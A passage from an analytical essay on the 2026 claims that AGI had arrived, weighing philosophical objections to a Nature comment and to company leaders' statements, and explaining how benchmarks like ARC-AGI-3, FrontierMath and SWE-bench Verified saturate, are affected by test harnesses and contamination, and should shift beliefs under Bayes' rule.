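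Most definitions of AGI leave out physical work. In the same thread, Will Conner suggested that a body matters because it lets a creature act and get feedback from its surroundings. If that's the reason, an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is getting some feedback too. Story's point is a stronger objection when applied to the other human abilities that Chen and colleagues drop from the requirements for AGI, because those are harder to dismiss.

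Chen and colleagues argue that a system can be generally intelligent without setting its own goals. They concede that present models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents mostly act only when a user starts them. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave accurate answers but only when asked. Conner found this argument far too hasty. He considers it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when it meets a new situation. On that view, an oracle that can't do so isn't generally intelligent, however good its answers are.

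A commenter on the Leiter Reports philosophy blog post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argued that in an unfamiliar situation nobody has specified the task, so somebody has to work out what is worth doing. If the user always does this, the commenter reasoned, some of the "general" intelligence belongs to the user.

That's a good argument, though it doesn't distinguish between having a capacity and using it. A consultant who only answers clients' questions is still generally intelligent, because she could do otherwise. It is unclear whether the models could. Another commenter thought the lack of self-made goals was "more like a product choice", since companies want predictable products, and cited research on agents that invent their own goals. If that's correct, the objection describes how companies set up their models and is little evidence of what the models could do. Both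 sides agree on the facts about current products but disagree about whether "general" covers choosing goals. OpenAI's charter supports Conner's view, since it refers to "highly autonomous systems".

The other difficulty for this argument is that language models need enormous amounts of text to learn, while children pick up concepts from a few examples. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good at chess as one who took a single year.

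This is true of chess. But if both masters now had to learn Go, we would bet on the one who took a year to master chess, and a *general* intelligence is supposed to cope with new games as well as familiar ones. The reply therefore works only for someone who already thinks intelligence is a level of skill. If intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skill, as Chollet defines it, the reply assumes what it needs to prove. One commenter at Leiter Reports made a similar complaint about resources. He wrote that comparing a person with a model backed by vast data and energy is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight.

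Models can also pick up a new pattern from examples in the prompt, without further training, which partly answers this objection. People can measure how well models do this in unfamiliar settings, so the disagreement is at least partly factual.

On hallucination (stating falsehoods with confidence), Chen and colleagues point out that humans also have false memories and biases and often assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi objected at Daily Nous that models make completely different mistakes from people. That alone is a weak objection, since Chen and colleagues never claimed that models think like us. A commenter replying to her made the stronger point that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge ends, while a language model's errors are unpredictable. Knowing what one doesn't know is a cognitive ability in its own right, and Google DeepMind includes it under metacognition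 in its list of ten faculties. A model would still need that ability even if it made no more errors than the average person.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. The piece, published in Marcus's newsletter, is a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that later writers weakened it to mean broad success on benchmarks. They find no evidence that any system has met the original standard.

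Gubrud and Goertzel meant different things by "AGI" from the start, but nearly all the early definitions were stricter than the one Chen and colleagues use. Under those older definitions, the *Nature* comment has not shown that AGI exists, though it may have shown that something else exists which also deserves a name.

A more radical objection is that the question has no single answer. In *Turing cycles*, P. D. Magnus objects more to the question than to the argument. He describes human-level intelligence as a grab bag of related abilities, and the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat them as one thing. In his view, AI has human-level intelligence in one sense and lacks it in another. He also thinks Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence", a fairly modest notion, to "AGI", a term that makes people think of the androids in *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*.

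One defence is that many useful words cover a mixed collection of things. Philosophers often use Wittgenstein's example, "game". Nobody can define it exactly, yet chess is plainly a game and a bus timetable isn't. Chen and colleagues rely on this point when they say that we can recognise clear cases without exact boundaries.

But clear cases help only with things that closely resemble them. People who have some of the abilities we group together as intelligence mostly have the others too, so we never had to decide which ones mattered. Language models can be strong in some and weak in others, as GPT-5's uneven profile showed. Another commenter at Leiter Reports imagined aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. It entertains them but involves no strategy or choices, so we could know everything about it and still not know whether to call it a game.

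Magnus's objection is the most convincing of those aimed at the definition, but it also applies to the sceptics' claim. If "human-level intelligence has arrived" has no single truth value, neither does "human-level intelligence is decades away".

Kenny Easwaran, also writing at Daily Nous, examined the assumption that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues consider the view that nobody has it coherent, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. They think Turing would also have assumed that humans have it. Easwaran doubts this. Turing had a precise notion of a universal computer, one that can run any program, but it isn't clear that he would have extended universality to intelligence. His paper asks whether machines can think and barely uses the word "intelligence" after the title. If human intelligence is only broad, Chen and colleagues' conditional conclusion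 still holds, because it compares models with people whatever kind of intelligence people have, but the term "general intelligence" overstates what both have.

### Objections to the inference

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. A machine that merely looked up its replies in a gigantic table, with a suitable reply to every conversation anyone could type, would do any keyboard task as well as a person, but nobody would call it intelligent. So intelligence can't simply be a matter of producing the right output.

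People usually answer that no such table could exist. A thousand-character conversation in a 30-symbol alphabet has about 10^1477 possible versions, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin calls this answer irrelevant because his argument was about concepts.

He's right about the concept, but the table is a weaker criticism of Chen and colleagues than it seems. They infer intelligence because it best explains the behaviour, and the table is too big to explain the behaviour of any system that fits in a data centre. Maudlin adds that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being bigger than the universe, as language models do. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

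His stronger point is that whether something is the best explanation depends on what else you know. In a grocery shop, a glance is enough to tell you that an apple grew on a tree. If you learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, and looking harder wouldn't make you biased against apples. We know that engineers built language models and trained them on human writing to produce more of the same. So Maudlin thinks we can reasonably refuse to draw the same conclusion about a model as we would about a person who behaved identically.

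A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose you start with even odds that something is intelligent, then see it do a thing any intelligent being would do. If an unintelligent thing would do it one time in a thousand, the odds rise to 1,000 to 1. But if the unintelligent alternative is an imitation built by engineers, which would do it half the time, the same behaviour raises the odds only to 2 to 1.

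The claim that the same evidence should count equally for people and machines is therefore too simple. How much less it should count for machines depends on the task. You would expect a system that imitates human text well to manage five minutes of pleasant conversation, so the Turing-test results lose most of their force. A correct proof of something nobody had proved before is much harder to produce by imitation, so the expert-level evidence loses less.

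In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) makes the fake-fruit complaint more sharply, arguing that it is circular to evaluate a system by the signals engineers built it to produce. He contends that Chen and colleagues depend on functionalism, the theory that whatever consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent, and that a language model is built to fool people who hold this theory.

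"Circular" is too strong. Schools train pupils on past papers and then examine them on similar ones. The results are weaker evidence of ability beyond the exam, but they aren't worthless, and a question the pupils could not have practised would be a better test. Salvaggio concedes that because code either runs or doesn't, a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same goes for mathematics. His objection is strongest where words are supposed to draw on experience, as when a model consoles a lonely person or writes about police violence. However fluent it is, a model has not lived through anything. Whether that kind of experience is part of intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined.

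Some experiments support Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Psychologists have long known that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 study, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do the same with new ones, but few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

For language models, they cite a 2025 study in which humans and models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the humans often lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm verdict, while the models tended to classify the source confidently, even when the material included explicit signs of uncertainty.

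This is good evidence of a weakness, and it fits the complaint that models don't know what they don't know. It doesn't work well as an argument against judging by behaviour, though, because the researchers found the difference by looking at behaviour beyond the final answer. Chen and colleagues could accept the result as further evidence and ask whether later models do better. An objection to behavioural evidence as such would need a difference in process that never shows up in anything the system does, and it's hard to see why that should matter to anybody deciding what to trust the system with.

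The "stochastic parrot" objection holds that models only recombine patterns from their training data, so they must fail on problems that are really new. A commenter at Leiter Reports with a doctorate in AI argued that models are good at interpolation (filling in between known examples) but break down at extrapolation (going beyond them), and he saw no reason to expect original proofs from them. Another commenter, who has written a book touching on the subject, replied that the two are hard to tell apart in data this complex, since nearly every new input lies outside the known examples in some respect. He pointed to the models that reached gold-medal level on new olympiad problems after practising on large numbers of problems with checkable answers.

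The evidence on original proofs has mostly gone against the sceptic, although the early results were somewhat overstated. A paper quoted in the thread, on AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, says the right expert could easily have solved any of them. Several solutions announced as new were already in the literature. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make much the same point, citing Terence Tao. But it is a strange objection that the right expert could have solved these problems, when the question is whether a system has reached the level of a person.

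Other commenters thought that models' knowledge is limited to text. One cited the statistician Gary Smith, who had asked current models for a picture of a possum with some body parts labelled. The models drew decent possums but placed the labels more or less at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. A commenter who works in computer vision blamed the way companies add vision components to existing models, and expected models to pass this test within one to three years.

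Brian Leiter, who runs the blog and teaches law, gave an example that better engineering wouldn't fix so easily. Judges' opinions cite only law and legally relevant facts, but legal realists hold that some decisions rest on policy or politics. The model has access only to the opinions, not the unwritten reasons, so it ends up deciding cases like a law student.

Another commenter asked whether that shows a lack of intelligence or just ignorance. It seems closer to ignorance, because a brilliant person who had read only published opinions would make the same mistake. The realists have published their view too, so a model can learn that judges hide their reasons, even if it can't learn what was hidden in a particular case. Leiter answered that such a model is still less intelligent than people who understand what courts do. That may be so, but the argument Chen and colleagues make requires only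 ordinary human intelligence, and most people don't know how appeal judges think either.

A last objection in the thread is that there is no single entity to call intelligent. The candidate could be GPT-5 itself or any one conversation with it. People have separate bodies, but companies decide where one model ends and the next begins. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give a model rights or blame. It matters less for the question of ability, because we can say what a given model can do with a given harness without deciding what counts as one AI.

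The objections to the inference show that conversation is poor evidence and that hard, new, checkable problems are better, but they don't show that behaviour can never be enough. The objections to the definition are stronger. Chen and colleagues still have a defensible claim about one meaning of general intelligence, but most forecasters use a different one.

### What Huang and Brockman claimed

Company leaders have also said that AGI has arrived, with far less argument. Huang's claim in March did come with a definition, supplied by his interviewer, Lex Fridman. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman proposed what he called a perhaps "ridiculous definition": an AI system that could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He asked whether that was five, ten, 15 or 20 years away. Huang answered, "I think it's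 now. I think we've achieved AGI."

Huang noted that Fridman had said a billion, "and you didn't say forever". An agent might create a little app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use, he said, and the business might fold soon afterwards. He added that plenty of companies in the early internet years had been no more sophisticated. He said an agent could build such a business, but didn't say that any had done it.

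Huang narrowed the definition in his answer. Fridman had asked about building and running a successful company, including finding customers and managing a team, but Huang talked about producing a hit. Hits also depend heavily on luck, as Huang more or less admitted when he said he couldn't have predicted those internet companies either. If a million agents each launch an app and one takes off, we learn something about the popularity of apps but little about that agent's ability. In any case, Fortune (2026) reported at the end of March that few AI researchers accept Fridman's definition.

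In September, neither Huang nor Brockman offered even a narrow definition of AGI. Huang's post was his third declaration that AGI had arrived, according to a later count by Fortune (2026). Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era and said he thought "we're there", but neither he nor OpenAI presented evidence that Astra meets the definition in the company's charter.

Nothing Huang or Brockman said commits them to the argument in *Nature*. Chen and colleagues claim only that models have the broad competence of an individual person, whereas "the AGI era" sounds like a claim about history.

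ARC Prize, whose test produced Astra's most impressive result, did not endorse the claim that AGI had arrived. Marcus questioned Huang's motive, asking whether he had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

### Who gains from the claim

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips are behind Astra, with 400,000 more on the way. Nvidia can expect to sell more chips as more people believe that such chips produce AGI. OpenAI, for its part, was worth $852 billion in the spring and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

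If Huang's financial interest would lead him to announce AGI whether or not it had arrived, his announcement is weak evidence that it has. But the interest isn't evidence that he's wrong. Nvidia also has an interest in saying that its new chips are faster than its old ones, and they usually are. We can check a claim about a chip by running the chip, and we can check Huang's March claim in a similar way, by looking for the agent with the billion-dollar company. In his September post, Huang doesn't say what to look for, which is a worse fault than his financial interest.

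On the first trading day after the September post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, according to Fortune. Nvidia had slipped 0.3% after the March podcast. Investors may not believe Huang, or they may have already priced in AGI, and one day's prices can't show which. Nor does Nvidia's fall mean that Huang had nothing to gain.

Critics also have something at stake. Marcus has argued against this approach to AI for many years, and conceding that it had produced AGI would damage his reputation. That isn't a reason to dismiss his reply to Chen and colleagues. Likewise, his and his co-authors' remark that weaker definitions of AGI spread as commercial incentives grew is a reason to examine those definitions, but it doesn't show that any of them is mistaken.

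For several years, a contract also made the word "AGI" worth a great deal of money. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had special access to its technology. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) describes an "AGI clause" that would have cut off this access if OpenAI created AGI, as defined in OpenAI's charter. The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, or at least to let Microsoft worry that it might, while Microsoft had a reason to deny it for as long as possible.

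The companies weakened the clause in October 2025. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that under the new terms, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, even after AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. It was unclear how the panel was supposed to decide.

It never had to, because on 27 April 2026 the companies announced another agreement, which dropped the clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, however far the technology advances, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI. The Irish Times put OpenAI's rate at 20%. A person familiar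 with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that Microsoft had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty", and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in July that the companies had revised the partnership again, but its lead item, the end of exclusivity, was already part of the April deal.

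OpenAI and Microsoft, the two companies with the most money at stake in the definition of AGI, thus replaced it with fixed dates. This changes how to read the September remarks by Brockman, OpenAI's president. A year earlier, people would have had to ask whether he was trying to get out of a contract. Under the April terms his remarks cost Microsoft nothing, so he no longer had that motive, and the panel that would have had to check his claim was gone.

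## What a saturated benchmark shows

With no expert panel to check claims like Brockman's, outsiders have to rely mostly on public test results. These were unusually hard to interpret in September 2026, because Astra reached the ceiling of several well-known tests at once. Some people concluded that the model must be generally intelligent, and others that the tests must have been poor. To judge either conclusion, readers need to know something about how a benchmark turns a set of tasks into a score, and what besides ability can raise that score.

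### How benchmarks wear out

To build a benchmark, researchers pick an ability, collect tasks that seem to require it, and write an answer key or a program that checks the answers. Careful researchers also keep some of the tasks secret and give the tasks to people, because a score of 60% means little without a human score to compare it with. The score shows how well a system did on those particular tasks, but it may not measure the ability the researchers had in mind. How well a test measures the intended ability is called its construct validity, a term from psychology. An arithmetic test written in difficult English has poor construct validity because it partly measures reading.

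A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. ARC-AGI-1, the set of static grid puzzles that Chollet published in 2019, is now saturated. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, nine entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between September and November 2026 all score 98.5%. Some of those models are presumably better at abstract reasoning than others, but their ARC-AGI-1 scores don't show which. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

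Benchmark scores rise partly because models get better. But companies also compete on popular benchmarks, and they can raise their scores in ways that do little to improve the ability being tested. In the crudest case, the test answers leak into the training data.

Keeping test questions secret used to protect a benchmark well, but the ARC Prize Foundation thinks it no longer does. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can get around the secrecy. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the benchmark's style, solve them and check the solutions with a program, then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, the training data includes so many puzzles of that style that the secret ones differ little from them, even though nobody leaked the secret ones.

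The foundation believes something like this happened to its first two benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of bare numbers and did not mention ARC. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the colour code ARC puzzles use. Its training data therefore almost certainly included a lot of ARC material, though we can't tell from this how much the material raised its score.

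### The games in ARC-AGI-3

The foundation tried to make ARC-AGI-3 harder to prepare for. Each task is a turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to click on a cell, and must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. An easy opening level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures so that knowledge of the world would not help. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The designers kept the other 110 secret and deliberately gave them different mechanics.

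*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the foundation's aim as a test that is "easy for humans, hard for AI". Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers could keep it if at least two of them finished every level. The common claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An average person playing all the games would probably score well below 100%.

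The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on whether the player wins. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, then

level score = (h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 1 for systems that beat the baseline. The baseline is roughly the middle performer among the people who completed the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

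Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. A system that completes the first three levels at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, for that game. If it needed twice as many actions as a human on those levels, it scores 10%. The final result is the average over all the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

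This rule makes weak systems look very weak. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every frontier model scored below 1% at the March launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. In April the foundation published a revised paper with an easier human baseline. Under the new scoring, the same Opus 4.6 model led with 0.50%, twice its March score.

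Progress was slow at first, then sped up. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called the score scandalously bad, because it was far below a person's, and scandalously good, because it was about 20 times that of OpenAI's previous model. He guessed that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued, and it was saturated in less than two months.

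### One model, two scores

Astra has two scores because it was tested under two sets of rules about memory. On the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes, and the rest of its reasoning is discarded after each move. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's software to carry the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise the older parts of a long session.

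According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the 62.7% run on the standard harness cost about $26,000, and the 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $19,000. The adapter mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its best standard result. On the standard harness, it scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%), which would be strange if the benchmark cleanly measured reasoning ability.

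Journalists could write opposite stories from these figures. Business Today's *OpenAI has announced GPT 6 Astra, says the “AGI era” has arrived* gave the 99.9% without mentioning a harness. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, led with the lower score. The most misleading coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as though both models had been tested under the same rules. TNW admits making this mistake in its launch coverage.

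Sol's score also depended heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the model's reasoning between moves and summarising old context, the same two features as in the later adapter. With them, Sol scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times its 7.8% on the standard harness, but OpenAI's title says "tripled", so the two scores may not come from the same games. From Sol to Astra, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% on the standard harness, and from about 38% to 99.9% with OpenAI's context management.

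Some harnesses do amount to cheating. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one around Opus 4.6 using three of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different unfamiliar game the model scored 0% with or without it. When a harness contains a strategy that happens to suit one game, the score partly reflects the work of the people who wrote the strategy.

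OpenAI's adapter contains no advice about ARC games. In July remarks reported by The Decoder, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. That rule seems sensible, and it makes 99.9% a fair description of a system that OpenAI's customers can use. One can still object that *ARC Prize 2025* had listed memory among the abilities the new games would require, and the adapter supplies part of that memory. Whether that counts against Astra is the same question raised earlier about an agent with a notebook. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass on the standard harness, and it now publishes both results.

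The 62.7% is also ambiguous because a system could get it either by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing the rest. ARC Prize observed that frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. So failed levels probably explain most of the missing points.

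With the adapter and at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This may be the most informative result, because before launch the foundation had expected an AI to need far more trial and error than a person, even on games it solved. Astra still costs more than a human tester. The 99.9% run cost an average of about $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set, whereas the foundation paid a human tester about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one solved.

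Later models have mostly followed the pattern. The standard scores for the last three models in this table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which covered the foundation's December announcement.

| Model | Standard harness | Best score with other settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
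| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

By the end of 2026, ARC-AGI-3 was thus saturated on one harness but still useful on the other. The ranking also depends on the harness, with OpenAI leading in the right-hand column and Anthropic leading by about 11 points in the middle one.

### Training for the test

A developer could also have trained a model on games of this kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July and was developed after the format became public. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than the older model when a game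 combined rules in a less familiar way.

Practice on similar games would be expected to produce that pattern, but it might also appear if Witness tests somewhat different skills. Ning says we can't tell from the results what data Anthropic used. Astra, another model released after the format was public, may also have practiced on similar games, and a high score on secret games can't rule that out. A better check would be to test Astra on new kinds of game that no developer had reason to prepare for.

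Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported a different complaint in October, that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimization. This doesn't fit the ARC-AGI-3 result well, because the foundation runs the official tests itself and its policy is to use the same short prompt for every model, telling it little more than that this is a game and the goal is to win. The complaint is stronger against scores that OpenAI measured itself.

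### Corrected exams in mathematics and code

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When Epoch introduced Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6%, according to an OpenAI figure cited by the AGI Society. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Astra then solved the one problem no earlier AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

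The two scores come from different versions of the exam. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, so the early scores may have been too low. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had faulty keys and the best model of 2025 had solved every one of them, its true score would have been only 47%, which still leaves an increase of about 50 points.

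SWE-bench Verified is a worse case. It consists of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. The model writes a fix for each problem, and tests check whether it works. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported a score of 80% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, up from 76.3% for the previous model.

Two months later OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

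These faults make each other worse. If the tests for 82 of the 500 problems can reject a correct answer, a flawless programmer might score as low as 84%. To score much higher, a model has to satisfy details in the tests that the problem never mentions. It might do so by luck, but a model that remembers the original fix has a large advantage. Rising scores near the top could therefore reflect memory. GPT-5.2's remaining failures were just as hard to interpret, because bad tests might account for many of the 100 problems it had failed. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

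### Part marks for office work

Tests of long computer and office tasks have not saturated. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam at launch, and gains since then have been modest. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the November model scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam. By comparison, the best result on ARC-AGI-3 rose by more than 99 points in six months, though the harness also changed.

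A model's score on such a test depends heavily on whether the test gives partial credit or requires the whole job. If an assignment has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one independently, it scores 95% on average with partial credit but gets everything right only 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36%. Someone who receives the finished work may care mostly about the 36%, because finding a single mistake can take nearly as long as doing the job.

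The 5.2-point gain is on a partial-credit measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. OpenAI also claimed a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2, but Fable was scored on 113 tasks and Astra on all 122, so a lead of that size isn't very secure.

Other tests are stricter. In Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, a submission must meet every requirement to pass, and a material error such as an invented citation reduces the score to zero. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. That is a large relative improvement, but it could mean a rise from 5% to 11% or from 40% to 85%, and a law firm would treat a model that passes 11% of the time very differently from one that passes 85% of the time.

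On AA-AnalystAgent, which asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts. Its average score on a single attempt could range from 62.5%, if it got the same questions right every time, to 91%, if every question were equally hard and its mistakes were random. A company that lets the model work unchecked needs to know which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

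AI has therefore saturated only certain kinds of benchmark, mostly those with short or self-contained tasks and exact answers. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the familiar explanation that models do best where answers are easy to check, but adds that their training must also cover the field well.

### Why the same result moves two people differently

Suppose that before Astra, Ana and Ben both thought there was a 20% chance of AGI within five years. They also agreed that if AGI was that near, ARC-AGI-3 had an 80% chance of saturating. But Ana thought the benchmark had only a 20% chance of saturating if AGI was further off, while Ben, who had seen many benchmarks saturate, put that chance at 70%.

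Now the benchmark saturates. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(near | saturated) = P(saturated | near) × P(near) / P(saturated)

The bottom of the fraction counts both ways in which the benchmark could have saturated, with AGI near and with AGI further off.

- For Ana: (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%.
- For Ben: (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.72 = 22%.

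Out of 100 possible futures, Ana and Ben both expect AGI to be near in 20, and the benchmark to saturate in 16 of those 20. In the other 80, Ana expects it to saturate in 16 and Ben expects it to saturate in 56. Once the benchmark has saturated, the chance that AGI is near is therefore 16 in 32 for Ana and 16 in 72 for Ben. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and repeating the 99.9% to Ben won't change his estimate. To do that, Ana would have to persuade him that systems far from AGI rarely pass tests like this one.

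By the same numbers, if the benchmark had not been saturated, Ana would have dropped from 20% to 6%, and Ben only to 14%. Anyone who thinks a pass is weak evidence must also think a failure is fairly weak evidence. So it is hard to justify citing the scores below 1% in March as strong evidence that AGI was far away, and then saying in September that ARC-AGI-3 was only a game.

How far Ben should update also depends on which event he is judging. A benchmark can have a 70% chance of saturating eventually but a much lower chance of saturating in under six months. ARC-AGI-1 had lasted about five years. If Ben would have put the chance of saturation within six months at 50% with AGI near and 20% otherwise, the news should have raised his estimate that AGI is near to 38%.

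Ana has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she treated FrontierMath as a separate test with the same probabilities, its saturation would raise her estimate from 50% to 80%. That would be justified only if the two results are independent once we know whether AGI is near. They probably aren't, because one improvement in how models reason through problems with checkable answers could have produced both.

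### Does passing prove anything?

Passing a benchmark shows that a system is general only if no narrower system could pass. ARC Prize's own competitions show that systems that aren't general can do well. The winner of a preview contest in 2025 scored 12.58% on hidden games with a small image-processing network that learned which moves changed the screen and otherwise searched by informed trial and error. This was about 34 times the best language model's score at the launch in March, although on different games. In December 2026, as Faisal reports, Tufa Labs won the main ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Nobody thinks its entry, which was built for the contest and had to run offline, is an AGI.

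Astra's result is better evidence than that, because OpenAI sells the same model for spreadsheets, programming and much else. But then the evidence for generality comes largely from those uses. ARC Prize says that it warned at launch that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and in September it explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In May it had been somewhat more generous about the games, writing in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation are "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". Both statements can be true, since real tasks make these demands and others, such as working out what a client wants when the client isn't sure.

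A model passing a test also doesn't show that the test was bad. A height chart that stops at 150 centimetres was still accurate until the child outgrew it. ARC-AGI-3 separated models that could work out an unfamiliar game from models that couldn't, and Astra now can, at least when it is allowed its memory. In March the foundation had called models' limited ability to handle new domains a key argument that they fell short of AGI. Anyone who relied on that argument should now give it less weight.

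A good reason to call a benchmark bad is a flaw that someone could find without knowing which models passed. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified are one example. If Ning's results on Witness hold up for Astra and later models, they point to a possible flaw in ARC-AGI-3. A score of 99.9% does not by itself identify a flaw.

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas, in the first quarter of 2027. Beforehand, Ana and Ben could each write down how likely they think a pass is within a year if AGI is near and if it is far off, and specify the harness. Whatever the result shows about AGI, anyone who has to change those estimates after seeing it will have learned something about their own reasoning.

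## Why the same systems look far from AGI to sceptics

Ben barely changed his view when ARC-AGI-3 saturated, so he needs a reason to think a system can pass such tests and still be far from AGI. Sceptics offer several reasons, and not all of them are compatible. Some think the method behind language models can't produce general intelligence. Others accept the method but say today's systems lack certain abilities, above all learning on the job. Still others hardly dispute what the systems can do, but expect firms and institutions to take decades to use them well. Sarma and colleagues treat this last view as a separate question, because a person can expect very capable machines soon and economic change late.

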